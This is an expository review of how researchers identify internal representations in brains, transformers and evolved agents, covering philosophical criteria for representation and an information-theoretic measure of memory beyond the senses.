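# Identifying internal representations in AI systems without assuming fixed referents

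## Internal states, symbols and referents

An internal state is the measured condition of an agent's inner parts at a given moment, such as the firing rates of a few hundred neurons or the numbers an artificial neural network computes before giving an answer. Many such states seem to carry knowledge of the world. Some cells in a rat's brain fire according to where the rat is, and the activity inside a language model changes with the topic of the text. To learn what a state stands for, researchers usually pick something in the world and search the system for a state that varies with it. They could also, at least in principle, find and test the state first, then determine its referent (the thing, property or situation it stands for) or leave it open.

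In *Use and usability*, a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use "internal state" as a deliberately neutral term for a measured state that may or may not turn out to be a representation. They also use "internal" broadly, allowing the system's boundary to include the body or parts of the environment.

### Activity as a point in a space

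Researchers normally write an internal state as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. For example, if three neurons fire 12, 0 and 40 times in a given second, their state is (12, 0, 40). This state is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. The set of all states the system could be in is its state space. As the firing rates change, the point traces a path through this space. Nobody can draw the space for ten thousand neurons, but researchers can still calculate the distance between two states or check whether a path returns to its starting point.

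Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of artificial neural networks, describes them as large numbers of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the activity arriving on its input lines and changes its own activity as a function of the sum. Each connection has a weight that scales whatever passes along it, and the network learns by changing its weights. The weights stay fixed while a trained network runs. The activations (the units' momentary levels of activity) differ with every input, and they make up the internal state. In some networks a single unit encodes a property of the world, and in others only the pattern across many units does.

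A direction is a line in the space of activations, and a state's position along it is one number computed from the whole vector. For the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the state above, the position is 0.6 × 12 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 40, or 39.2. If a direction lies along one neuron's axis, the position is that neuron's firing rate, but most directions mix many neurons. If position along some direction rises and falls with how favourable a film review is, a researcher will be inclined to say that the direction measures sentiment.

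### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector that combines an embedding for the token with, in the standard description, another for its position in the sequence. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every later component takes as input and adds to.

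The additions come in layers. Write h(l) for the stream at one position after layer l. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update, in slightly different notation, as

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m(l) that of its feed-forward network. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

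An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it forms a weighted mix of information from the streams there and at earlier positions, and adds the result to the current position's stream. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head at "are" might bring in the fact that "keys" is plural. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that the feed-forward network, by contrast, operates only on the current position. Since no head has access to later tokens, only the last position can draw on the whole input.

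Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A passage of a hundred tokens therefore produces 3,200 vectors, one for each position after each layer. Researchers can record all of them exactly, which gives them far more complete access to the model than neuroscientists have to a brain.

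Two properties of the stream matter when looking for representations in it. First, every update is an addition, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods, treats this as critical for analysis. Second, no operation in the stream singles out individual entries of the vector. A feature may lie along any direction, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what trained networks compute).

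Much of the field's work concerns directions in a network's internal state. The linear representation hypothesis holds that these directions are effective basic units of representation. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) distinguishes between measurement, where researchers use a direction to read a property from the state, and intervention, where they shift the state along a direction. Both succeed often enough to make a weak version of the hypothesis credible. The strong version, which holds that directions best describe every concept, faces counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

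### Vehicle, content and referent

Suppose you see a cab coming towards you and step back onto the kerb. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses a similar case to ask how a thing in the street can guide behaviour planned inside a head. The popular answer is that you are in a state that is about the cab. In this example, the vehicle is the pattern of neural activity in your visual system, the physical state that does the representing. Its content is what it conveys about the world, that a cab is approaching. The referent is the cab itself.

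An internal state can represent a cab even when no cab is there. If you mistake a yellow van for a cab, your brain may be in the same state as if you were seeing a cab, with the same content, but that content is false. If you are hallucinating, the road is empty, but your brain still contains the state that carries the content, which is called the vehicle.

Philosophers use the word "vehicle" partly because they sometimes need to talk about a state without deciding what it is about, or whether it is about anything. Martínez notes that they usually tell vehicles apart by their effects on later processing.

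The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that psychology should not sort mental states by what they mean, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* recounts. Psychology looks for causes of behaviour, he reasoned, and what a state can cause depends on its own structure. What it means depends on outside matters such as its history and surroundings, so meaning can play no causal role in the explanation. Stich later had second thoughts about several of these issues. One worry is that someone who knew only the structure of your state could perhaps predict that your legs would move, but would have trouble explaining why moving them was a good idea, because that depends on the cab. The argument is therefore a better reason to begin with vehicles than to study only them.

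### Thought as operations on symbols

In the classical picture of the mind, vehicles are symbols, and a system thinks by operating on them. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon described a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, which combine into larger expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object when it lets the system affect that object or behave in ways that depend on it. Their physical symbol system hypothesis was that such a machine has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything generally intelligent will prove on analysis to be such a machine. They offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

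The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language with words and sentences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a mental word that denotes whales combines with one that denotes mammals to form a mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals. From this sentence and another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, the mind infers a third, that Moby Dick is a mammal. The inference is a causal sequence of physical events, and it works because the same word for whales appears in both premises and makes the same contribution to each.

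The classical picture requires parts that recur and keep their meaning from one thought to the next, but not every classical symbol is permanently tied to one object. Rescorla (2023), in *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describes a view on which a mental word for "here" denotes a different place each time the thinker moves. The rule that maps the thinker's location to the place denoted stays fixed.

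Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of units, rejected the inner sentences but kept representation, as Fodor and Pylyshyn emphasize. Their example is a network model of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Each unit stands for a visual feature of one orientation. Rival features inhibit each other, and the network settles into one of two stable states. In such models, a unit's label gives the content of the network's state when that unit is active. The designer chooses these labels, but a network that has learned from data has none, so anyone who wants them has to work out what they should be.

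### Behaviour without a stored model

The opposing tradition doubts that an agent needs an inner stand-in for the world, or at least that it needs one nearly so often. Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, retells the case of a simple machine that does use one, a robot built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins that roams a tabletop with no sensor for the edge. Its main wheels drive two small wheels, which shift a piece of sandpaper cut to the shape of the table. The position of the small wheels on the paper always matches the robot's position on the table. When the small wheels hit a ridge at the border of the paper, a circuit closes and an alarm rings for someone to rescue the robot. The robot relies on the sandpaper as a model of the table.

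*Intelligence without Representation* (2020), a historical essay named after a paper by Rodney Brooks, quotes his complaint that traditional AI had come to expect an objective model of the world, one that picked out separate entities, tracked them over time and matched them one to one with the agent's representations. The insect-like robots Brooks built in the late 1980s and early 1990s had no central model of this sort, and they coped with real surroundings better than earlier machines had.

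People also seem to get by without such models sometimes. Keijzer gives the example of finding one's way across a city. People can usually do this by recognising a few corners where they have to turn and otherwise following the street. Martínez describes how a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it appears to move at constant velocity. The fielder then arrives in the right place without having predicted it, though in theory they could also estimate the ball's position and acceleration and calculate where it will land.

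The dynamical approach generalises from examples like these. It treats an agent as a set of quantities that change together in continuous time, according to equations, with the brain as only part of the set. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes van Gelder and Port, who took the cognitive system to be the whole of nervous system, body and environment, each part influencing the others at every moment. Van Gelder's favourite illustration was the governor on a steam engine, which has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. Van Gelder argued that "standing for" was too simple a relation to describe how the arms and engine interact, since each is always acting on the other. The angle of the arms nevertheless tracks the engine's speed rather well, so a researcher looking for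 an internal correlate of that speed would quickly find one.

Most cognitive scientists kept the idea of representation. Keijzer identifies two main replies to the critics. The first was that they had attacked only complete models of the world, while representations can be much more modest. Brooks himself later objected to being read as an opponent of all representation. The second was that the impressive cases mostly involved moving around, and that language, memory and reasoning would be different. Keijzer thinks these replies concede too much to the old view. In his view, the states that dynamical models use in place of representations have such a different role that they need a different name.

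Mitchell's *Theories of structure versus theories of change* (1998) argues that explaining cognition requires accounts of both structure and change, and that the hard part is understanding how working information-processing structures can arise within a dynamical system. This approach lets us ask whether anything symbol-like has formed in a trained network, even though the network is a continuous system.

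### The usual procedure and what it assumes

Experimenters mostly proceed the same way whichever picture they favour. They vary something in the world, such as the angle of a bar on a screen, and check whether the internal state they record depends statistically on that variable. If it does, they name the state after the variable. The standard example in *Causal Theories of Mental Content* is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who monitored cells in the visual cortex and looked for properties in the visual field to which each cell responded preferentially. Whether such dependence is enough to make a state a representation is disputed, but the method has been very productive for finding candidates.

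Correlating a cell's activity with a variable assumes that the experimenter has chosen the right variable. Baker and colleagues point out that a so-called edge detector in the visual cortex could equally represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, or a small element of some texture. These tend to occur together, so the cell's activity correlates with all of them, and more data of the same kind will not show which one it represents. Correlation also cannot reveal a variable that nobody thought to test, and an animal or a network may well divide up its world in ways that people have no words for.

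The procedure also assumes that a state keeps its meaning. Researchers label states using one set of recordings and apply the same labels to the next, though the task, the surroundings or the system itself may have changed in between. Strong correlations don't show that the labels are still right. Baker and colleagues consider a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who at first reaches left for things on the right. That person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but the states now correspond to different places. A researcher using the old labels would get every location backwards, even though the correlations were as strong as before.

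Labelling an internal state also assumes that it is a discrete unit, such as a neuron or a direction, with clear boundaries. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's remark that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's play, but nothing in the program amounted to that thought. The tendency came from many lower-level steps. Fodor answered that a system has to represent explicitly only what it actually consults, and that a rule can be built into its workings without being written down. This is a fair defence of the language of thought, but it does not help researchers locate the state. Knowledge that shows in behaviour may have no separate internal state that carries it, and in a system that changes continuously, it may be unclear where one state stops and the next begins.

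If these assumptions can fail, it is worth finding out how much researchers can do without them. Can they identify an internal state, and recognise it when it recurs, before deciding what it refers to? How could they find such a state among thousands of dimensions without a starting list of variables? And what else would have to be true of the state, or of the system around it, for it to count as a symbol?

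## What makes an internal state a representation

Suppose a rat has learned to run a maze for cheese. Electrodes in its brain record a pattern of firing, R, whenever the rat reaches the north junction, where it has to turn left. Many neuroscientists would be content to say that R represents the north junction. A philosopher would probably ask what R does for the rat, and whether R could ever be wrong.

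Baker and colleagues sort the usual criteria for a representation into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the agent's goals or come in a format the agent could use. At Level 3, the agent must use it. They stress that higher levels are not better, since each suits different research. When they polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers placed their thinking at a higher level than their published work, and nobody placed it lower. The poll was small and informal, but the results fit the suspicion that people often mean more by "represents" than their data can support.

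### Information, usability and use

R carries information about the rat's location if the two depend on each other statistically. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, writes as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise in learning its value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once you know Y. If the rat visits the four junctions equally often, the entropy of its location is 2 bits. Knowing whether R is present leaves about 1.19 bits on average, so R carries about 0.81 bits of information about location. If R also appears on one in five visits to the south junction, which looks much the same, it carries only about 0.70 bits.

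Level 1 requires only that a state's mutual information with what it represents be above zero, so many states qualify. By this standard, the rat's heart rate represents its excitement, and a state that varies with the texture of the walls represents the texture, even if the rat has no interest in it. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the junction represents R as much as R represents the junction. This broad definition is convenient for computer scientists, who can call the activity in any layer of a network a representation of the input, then compare layers by how much task-relevant information they keep, without first settling a philosophical dispute.

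Level 1 offers no way to identify a mistake, though. When R appears at the south junction, the recordings fit equally well with the rat mistaking it for the north junction and with R correctly representing "the north junction or something that looks like it". A rat that imagines a route it has never taken is also hard to account for at Level 1, because the state has nothing in the rat's surroundings to depend on.

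At Level 2, the researcher adds assumptions about what the rat is trying to do. Finding the cheese requires telling the junctions apart, so R's appearance at the south junction now counts as a misrepresentation. The researcher excludes wall texture as useless, but includes it again if they describe the task as getting food by any means, since the rat might be able to climb out over a rough wall.

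Whether a state counts as a representation can also depend on the format of its information. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder cannot extract it. Later visual areas rearrange the information so that a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of firing rates, can extract it. This rearrangement gains nothing by the Level 1 measure, because processing a signal can preserve or destroy information about its source but never add any. At Level 2, the later areas represent the object and the retina does not, which explains what the processing is for. This conclusion depends on which decoder is assumed, just as an encrypted file is usable only to someone with the key.

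The imagined route also qualifies at Level 2, since it could help on a future run. But the researcher supplies both the task and the decoder, and Level 2 provides no way to settle a disagreement about either. R could also pass every usability test even if the rest of the brain doesn't use it.

Researchers intervene on R to test whether the rat uses it. If suppressing R makes the rat turn the wrong way at the north junction, and inducing R elsewhere makes it turn left, the rat is using R. Level 3 ties misrepresentation to particular mistakes. When the rat turns left at the south junction and runs into a wall, the state that misrepresents is the one whose effects would have been appropriate at the north junction. The rat can also turn the wrong way when R is accurate, because of a fault further downstream. Baker and colleagues call this misuse.

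Evidence that a system uses a state does not settle what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog's strike at its prey. They still disagree about whether this activity means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes knowledge that has yet to affect behaviour, such as a foreign phrase memorised by sound alone. Similarly, a rat that has explored a maze with no food in it may have learned the layout without yet using it.

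### Can experimenters observe representations?

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate representations. They reject the starting point of much of the philosophical debate, which treats representations as theoretical posits that scientists infer to explain behaviour. They think representations have become observable in the same way as the structure of nerve tissue did. Whether nerve fibres form one continuous network or consist of separate cells was a theoretical question until better staining and microscopes let scientists observe the answer.

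A sensory state meets their criteria if it carries information about something outside the system, belongs to a range of similar states that map systematically onto a range of similar external conditions, and guides behaviour. A motor state must correlate with a future condition, belong to a similar mapping, and cause the movements that bring that condition about. Both sets of criteria depend on the function of the system that produces the states. A sensory system's function is to track conditions in the world, so a sensory state that occurs when its condition is absent misrepresents the world.

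A clear example is area MT in the monkey's visual cortex. Almost every neuron there responds most strongly to motion in one direction, and neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to similar directions. When experimenters electrically stimulated one spot, the monkeys' judgements of a moving display shifted towards the direction that neurons at that spot respond to most. Inactivating MT with chemicals made the monkeys much worse at judging motion but no worse at other visual discriminations.

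A memory experiment is more similar to the rat example. Researchers genetically tagged the cells that were active while an animal was in one chamber. They later used light to stimulate those cells while shocking the animal's foot. Back in the original chamber, the animal froze, although it had never been shocked there. The natural reading is that the stimulated cells stood in for the chamber during the shock.

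These experiments show convincingly that the states exist and affect behaviour, but their function is harder to observe. A recording shows what a cell responds to, and stimulation shows what the response causes. The claim that the system produces the state *in order to* track motion also requires a theory of biological function. The claim that anything with such a function is a representation depends on a definition, which a sceptic can dispute while accepting every result.

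### Mediating states

Markman and Dietrich (2000), in *In Defense of Representation*, looked for a definition of representation that sceptics could accept. They noticed that critics mostly objected to particular properties that classical models gave to representations, and that hardly anyone denied that agents have internal states carrying information. They call these mediating states and define them by four conditions: a system whose changing internal states include goals, an environment that also changes, information flowing between the two in both directions, as in a feedback loop, and internal processes that act on the system's states, respond to them and serve its goals. The last condition excludes a sunburn, which carries information about time spent in the sun but serves no goal. A thermostat qualifies, because a goal can be implicit in how a system works.

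Five other properties are optional: a mediating state may be enduring, discrete, abstract, governed by rules, or compositional (made of parts that fill roles). Different tasks require different properties. R lasts only while the rat is at the junction, but whatever allows R to recur the next day has to endure. Markman and Dietrich make the same point about artificial networks, where each activation pattern is replaced by the next but the weights have to persist for the network to learn.

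They also argue that some tasks need discrete states. A system that compares words only by the overall similarity of their vectors can find synonyms, but it will struggle with antonyms, since the vectors for "up" and "down" are very similar except along one dimension. This is a good objection to relying on overall similarity, but a system that could read that dimension separately would presumably manage. The task may therefore require only access to one component of the vector, rather than a discrete state.

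Markman and Dietrich explain error using the example of someone who wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes for the dog. The person's visual system has correctly registered edges and shadows. Markman and Dietrich give this lowest step a conditional probability of 1, meaning that if the low-level features are active, the conditions that activate them are present. The judgement "dog" inherits this information with a lower probability, and the mistake occurs at this step. On this account, the rat at the south junction has correctly registered two walls and a gap but mistaken them for the north junction. Markman and Dietrich admit that they have no full theory of how higher states inherit information. Neurons also fire spontaneously, so a probability of exactly 1 seems too high even for the lowest step.

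The definition is still useful because it lets us establish whether a mediating state exists without deciding what that state means. Mendel could similarly describe what genes did without knowing anything about DNA sequences.

### The case against

In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defends the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, which he treats as an open empirical hypothesis. His best-known argument, from the steam-engine governor, poses a problem for all the criteria so far. A computational governor would measure the engine's speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. The real governor doesn't go through these steps, and van Gelder denied that the angle of its arms represents anything.

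Yet the angle carries information about speed in a format that the valve linkage can use, and the linkage does use it, so the angle meets the criteria at all three levels. Markman and Dietrich accept this and say that the governor has a mediating state, though a transient one. One could equally conclude that the criteria are too weak. Either way, the governor shows only that a device can regulate something well without separate stages of measurement and calculation. It doesn't show whether rats choose their routes that way.

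Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, argues that the criteria have become too weak, and that many scientists now use "representation" to mean little more than an inner state with causes and effects. His "job description challenge" asks theorists to explain how a state functions as a representation in a physical system, in a way that makes its content relevant to what it does. A biologist who says that an organ contains a pump, but then explains that the pump absorbs a chemical, has described a sponge. Similarly, someone who calls R a representation, but then explains that the junction triggers R and R triggers a left turn, has described a relay.

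This challenge is separate from the question of where content comes from. A compass needle gets its content from the way its position depends on magnetic north, but it works as a representation when a walker consults it to choose a direction. Someone could fully understand the magnetism without understanding that role. Since a brain contains no walker, the theorist has to find a user for the representation that is not itself a little mind. Ramsey thinks this is possible for structures that resemble what they represent, as maps do, but not for mere detectors. By his standard, R would have a stronger case if it belonged to an internal layout of the maze that the rat could use to work out a detour when someone blocked its usual path.

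He also treats the possibility of error as part of what we ordinarily mean by representation, so a state that could never be wrong would not qualify. He admits, though, that the analysis depends partly on a judgement about which roles look representational. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the rat and still disagree about whether R is a representation.

Thomson and Piccinini list Frances Egan among the sceptics who think that content plays no causal or explanatory role, even if neuroscientific models do contain representations. On her account, the core of a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Part of the rat's brain, for example, might add up small movement vectors to give a total displacement. That description would stay true if someone wired the same circuit into a machine that had nothing to do with space. Calling the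 total "the way back to the nest" adds an explanatory gloss, which connects the mathematics to the scientist's original question of how the rat gets home. Without the gloss, nobody could see why computing that sum helps the rat. But the gloss belongs to the explanation rather than to the circuit, so the same circuit could need a different gloss in another setting.

The experiment with the tagged cells gives some reason to doubt this view, because the researchers could predict where the animal would freeze from knowing which chamber the cells were about. Egan could answer that the cells' history of activity in that chamber was enough for the prediction, and that content added nothing. If she is right, what R refers to depends partly on what the researcher is trying to explain.

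### Tasks that need absent information

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that the critics' examples were too easy. A governor is always in contact with its engine, but some problems are "representation-hungry". Ryder's *Problems of representation I* (2009) describes two kinds of these problems that Clark distinguished.

In one kind of case, an agent has to coordinate its behaviour with something that is not reliably present to it. A flower can keep facing the sun without any internal stand-in, because the sun acts on it directly. Cheese in a maze cannot guide a rat's first turn in that way if the rat can neither see nor smell it from there. Desert ants face the same difficulty. After wandering across featureless ground, an ant can walk the correct distance home in a straight line, whatever route it took out.

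In the other kind, the relevant thing is present but takes physical forms that have too little in common. Acts of moral turpitude are an extreme example. They may look nothing like one another, and an act that looks just like one of them may not count because a young child committed it. To respond to such acts as a group, an agent seems to need some inner state that they all produce.

Ecological psychologists, who think that agents can perceive much of what they need directly from their surroundings, argue that few tasks require internal representations. For example, whether you can climb a flight of stairs depends on the height of the steps, the length of your legs and a few other quantities. You can perceive the combination of these quantities directly, so you don't need to imagine climbing. Ryder accepts this example but notes that ecological psychologists have yet to persuade mainstream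 cognitive scientists that spatial navigation works the same way.

Memory strongly supports the reply from absent information. Thomson and Piccinini point out that if an animal's behaviour carries information about a cue that disappeared some seconds ago, something inside the animal must have carried at least as much in the meantime. This assumes that the cue can affect the behaviour only through the animal's internal state, and that the surroundings have kept no trace of it. Some young songbirds hear an adult's song and begin to copy it only months later, without rehearsing in between, so the song must have left a lasting trace in the bird. This argument shows that an internal state exists, but not where it is. It also doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge, because a bruise carries information forward in time too.

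### Four conditions for language models

Yetman combines several of these demands in an account meant to apply to language models as well as animals. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- **Information:** R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability:** S can exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z.
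- **Role:** R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

He holds that the conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary.

His running example is a map of Toronto. A person exploits the map's information by navigating with it, but not by soaking up spilled milk with it. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had available, but it does not represent them, because the person finding their way does nothing that concerns ink. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in the conditions, including changes that never occur. By these standards, R must guide the rat's turn through its link to the junction, and must still do so when someone dims the lights or starts the rat from the other end of the maze.

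Yetman uses the account to argue that language models sometimes rely on representations, against the view that they are enormous look-up tables, which pair each input with a stored output. A plain look-up table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain. Besides Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of board games, he cites a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when they shuffled the pairings at random. When they instead changed all the pairings systematically, so that each code had an unfamiliar name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%.

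Success on new inputs makes pure memorisation implausible, but Yetman does not treat it as proof of representation, because it does not identify the internal state responsible. Identifying that state requires interventions.

Yetman also does not require that a state be capable of misrepresenting to count as a representation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, whose criteria for language models are otherwise similar, includes this condition because she wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will fail reliably, while a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who never leaves them. Success therefore depends on both the map and how it is used.

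This is a good reason not to define representation by success, but it is no reason to deny that representations can be wrong. His conditions allow for error because R needs only to reduce uncertainty about the junction, as it does when it carries 0.70 bits. Once the rat's behaviour shows that R is about the north junction, R's occurrence at the south junction is a mistake.

### When the referent has to come first

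These criteria differ in how early a researcher has to say what a state stands for. All four of Yetman's conditions mention z, so a researcher needs a candidate for z before applying them. Thomson and Piccinini likewise require information about a particular external condition. At Level 1, mutual information needs two variables, and in an animal experiment the researcher has to choose the second. With artificial networks, researchers can partly avoid this choice by using the whole input as the second variable, without picking out any feature of it. At Level 2, researchers have to name both the variable they want to decode and the task that makes it useful.

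At Level 3, researchers can test whether internal activity matters before asking what it is about. For example, they can silence part of the rat's brain, find that the rat no longer solves the maze, and then ask what the missing activity was about. Research on the frog has been in roughly that position for decades. With artificial networks, engineers can also compare states directly through stitching, which Baker and colleagues describe. They feed the internal activity of one network into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, the two had compatible states, whatever those states mean.

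Several of the other accounts also let theorists settle a state's content later. Markman and Dietrich require the state to have an informational link to the surroundings, but they don't require theorists to decide what it means. Ramsey allows theorists to postpone their account of content as long as they can explain the state's role. On Egan's view, theorists give the mathematical description first and add the gloss of content afterward.

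Still, a stroke would also stop the rat from solving the maze, and a stroke doesn't represent anything. To show that R affects the rat's turns because of what it represents, the experimenter has to predict a specific error, such as a left turn at the south junction when R appears there. That prediction requires a hypothesis about which place R represents.

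## Measuring what an agent's internal states hold beyond its senses

Much of what a rat's brain registers about a junction is also available from its eyes and whiskers at that moment. When a task depends on something the rat can't currently sense, that information has to come from its internal states. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a way to measure this extra information. They called the measure R, so from here on R means a number of bits instead of the rat's firing pattern.

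### Subtracting the senses

Entropy, or average surprise, has a simple formula. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict. Conditional mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces another's entropy when you already know a third.

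Marstaller and colleagues write E for the environment, S for the agent's sensors and M for its internal states, including the nodes that drive its motors. They define R as the conditional mutual information between E and M given S:

R = I(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S, M)

H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains once you know the sensor readings, and H(E|S, M) is the uncertainty that remains once you also know the internal state.

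Suppose E is a coin equally likely to show heads or tails. The agent saw it earlier, but its sensor is now blank. Its memory bit M matches the coin 90% of the time. With the sensor blank, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Knowing M reduces this to 0.47 bits, so R is about 0.53 bits.

Now suppose the sensor works, with the same 90% accuracy, and M just copies it. M still matches the coin 90% of the time, and the mutual information between M and the coin is still 0.53 bits. But anyone who knows the sensor reading learns nothing more about the coin from M, so both terms are 0.47 bits and R is zero.

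A camera scores zero for the same reason. Its internal state is a fixed function of the light on its sensor chip, so the picture it is taking now adds nothing to what the chip registered. An hour-old picture on the memory card could put R above zero, for example by showing a parked car that is no longer in view. Marstaller and colleagues also object that a camera has no goals and learns nothing from its pictures, but the formula has no term for either.

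R depends on the senses as well as the memory, so giving an agent better senses can lower its R without changing its memory. If a perfect sensor shows the coin half the time and is blank otherwise, the original memory bit contributes 0.53 bits when the sensor is blank and nothing when it shows the coin, so R averages about 0.27 bits.

R can also exceed the mutual information between M and E. Suppose the sensor shows a random bit, and M records only whether that bit matches the coin. Neither bit alone gives any information about the coin, but together they determine it, so I(E:M) is zero and R is 1 bit. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) note in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* that the information shared by all three variables, I(E:M) minus R, is mostly negative. Memory in these agents is therefore often most informative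 when combined with the current senses.

### Agents that catch blocks

Marstaller and colleagues tested R on simulated agents. Each agent sits on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join up. A small block (two units wide) or a large one (four units wide) falls towards it, moving one unit down and one unit sideways at each step. The agent can move one unit left or right or stay still. After 20 steps, it should be under a small block or clear of a large one.

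The agent has four upward-looking sensors, two on each side of a two-unit blind spot. Each sensor registers only whether a block is somewhere above it. Of the eight readings that can occur, three determine the block's size, but none shows which way the block is moving. The agent therefore has to combine readings from different moments.

The researchers evolved the networks that control the agents. They began with random networks, scored 100 at a time on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction, and gave the better scorers more offspring, with mutations. They continued for 10,000 generations and repeated this 200 times for each of two network types, Markov brains and artificial neural networks. Both types had ten internal nodes as well as the four sensors and two motor nodes. In the Markov brains, every node was either on or off, and logic gates with evolved wiring updated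 the nodes. In the artificial neural networks, each node's activity was a smooth function of a weighted sum of its inputs. The researchers recorded every node's state during play and calculated R from how often each combination of states occurred.

Average R rose over the generations in both types, but more in the Markov brains. The Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural networks made 77 correct decisions out of 80. Across the final Markov brains, R and fitness had a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean that ranking the runs by R or by fitness gives the same order. Across the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

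The researchers suggest that neural networks form memories less easily because they can compute only with weighted sums, while Markov brains can use any logical operation. The measurement may also have lowered R for the neural networks. To calculate it, the researchers reduced each node's activity to on or off, which can remove information about the environment but not add any. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their argument strictly holds only when activity is divided into many very narrow ranges, and they used two, the fewest possible.

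Other results suggest that the Markov brains came to rely on their internal states. The mutual information between their sensor readings and their next action rose early in evolution and then fell, so the latest readings explained less and less of what they did. In both types of agent, R was higher when E described the world one step earlier than when it described the present. It peaked at two steps and fell at three, possibly because an agent needs at least two readings to tell which way a block is moving.

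In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) made R part of the selection process by multiplying each agent's fitness by a factor that grew with its R. Agents then adapted faster and reached a higher average fitness. This is better evidence that R measures something useful than the correlation alone, though rewarding agents for having longer genomes helped even more. They also explain that R does not always predict success, because an agent could have information about an approaching threat and fail to respond, or it could succeed by reacting only to its sensors.

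### Single nodes and single features

To learn what the information was about, Marstaller and colleagues described the environment with four binary features: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was small or large, and which way it was moving. They could then calculate R for one feature in one node, such as I(position:M₁₂|S) for the block's position in node 12. The first feature is an odd choice because the sensors determine it, so by definition it contributes nothing to R at any single moment. In 2018, Hintze and colleagues used only the other three.

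In one successful Markov brain, some nodes carried mainly one feature and others carried several. The scores for single nodes don't add up to the score for the whole network, because nodes can duplicate each other's information or carry it only in combination. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, found an example of the latter in a Markov brain that had evolved to repeat inputs after a delay and did so perfectly. Two of its memory nodes together determined the input from eight steps earlier, but neither alone carried any information about it. They compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher in which the message is unreadable without a random key.

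A low score for every single node is weak evidence that a network lacks information about a feature, so Bohm and colleagues search for the smallest set of nodes that predicts it. Eight memory nodes form 255 possible sets, and each extra node roughly doubles that number, so a complete search soon becomes impractical.

Hintze and colleagues used the scores for single nodes to compare Markov brains with plain recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back in as input, and with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with extra components for keeping information over time. They evolved 400 populations of each type on a similar block-catching task and studied the 154 Markov brains, 130 plain recurrent networks and 64 LSTMs that performed perfectly.

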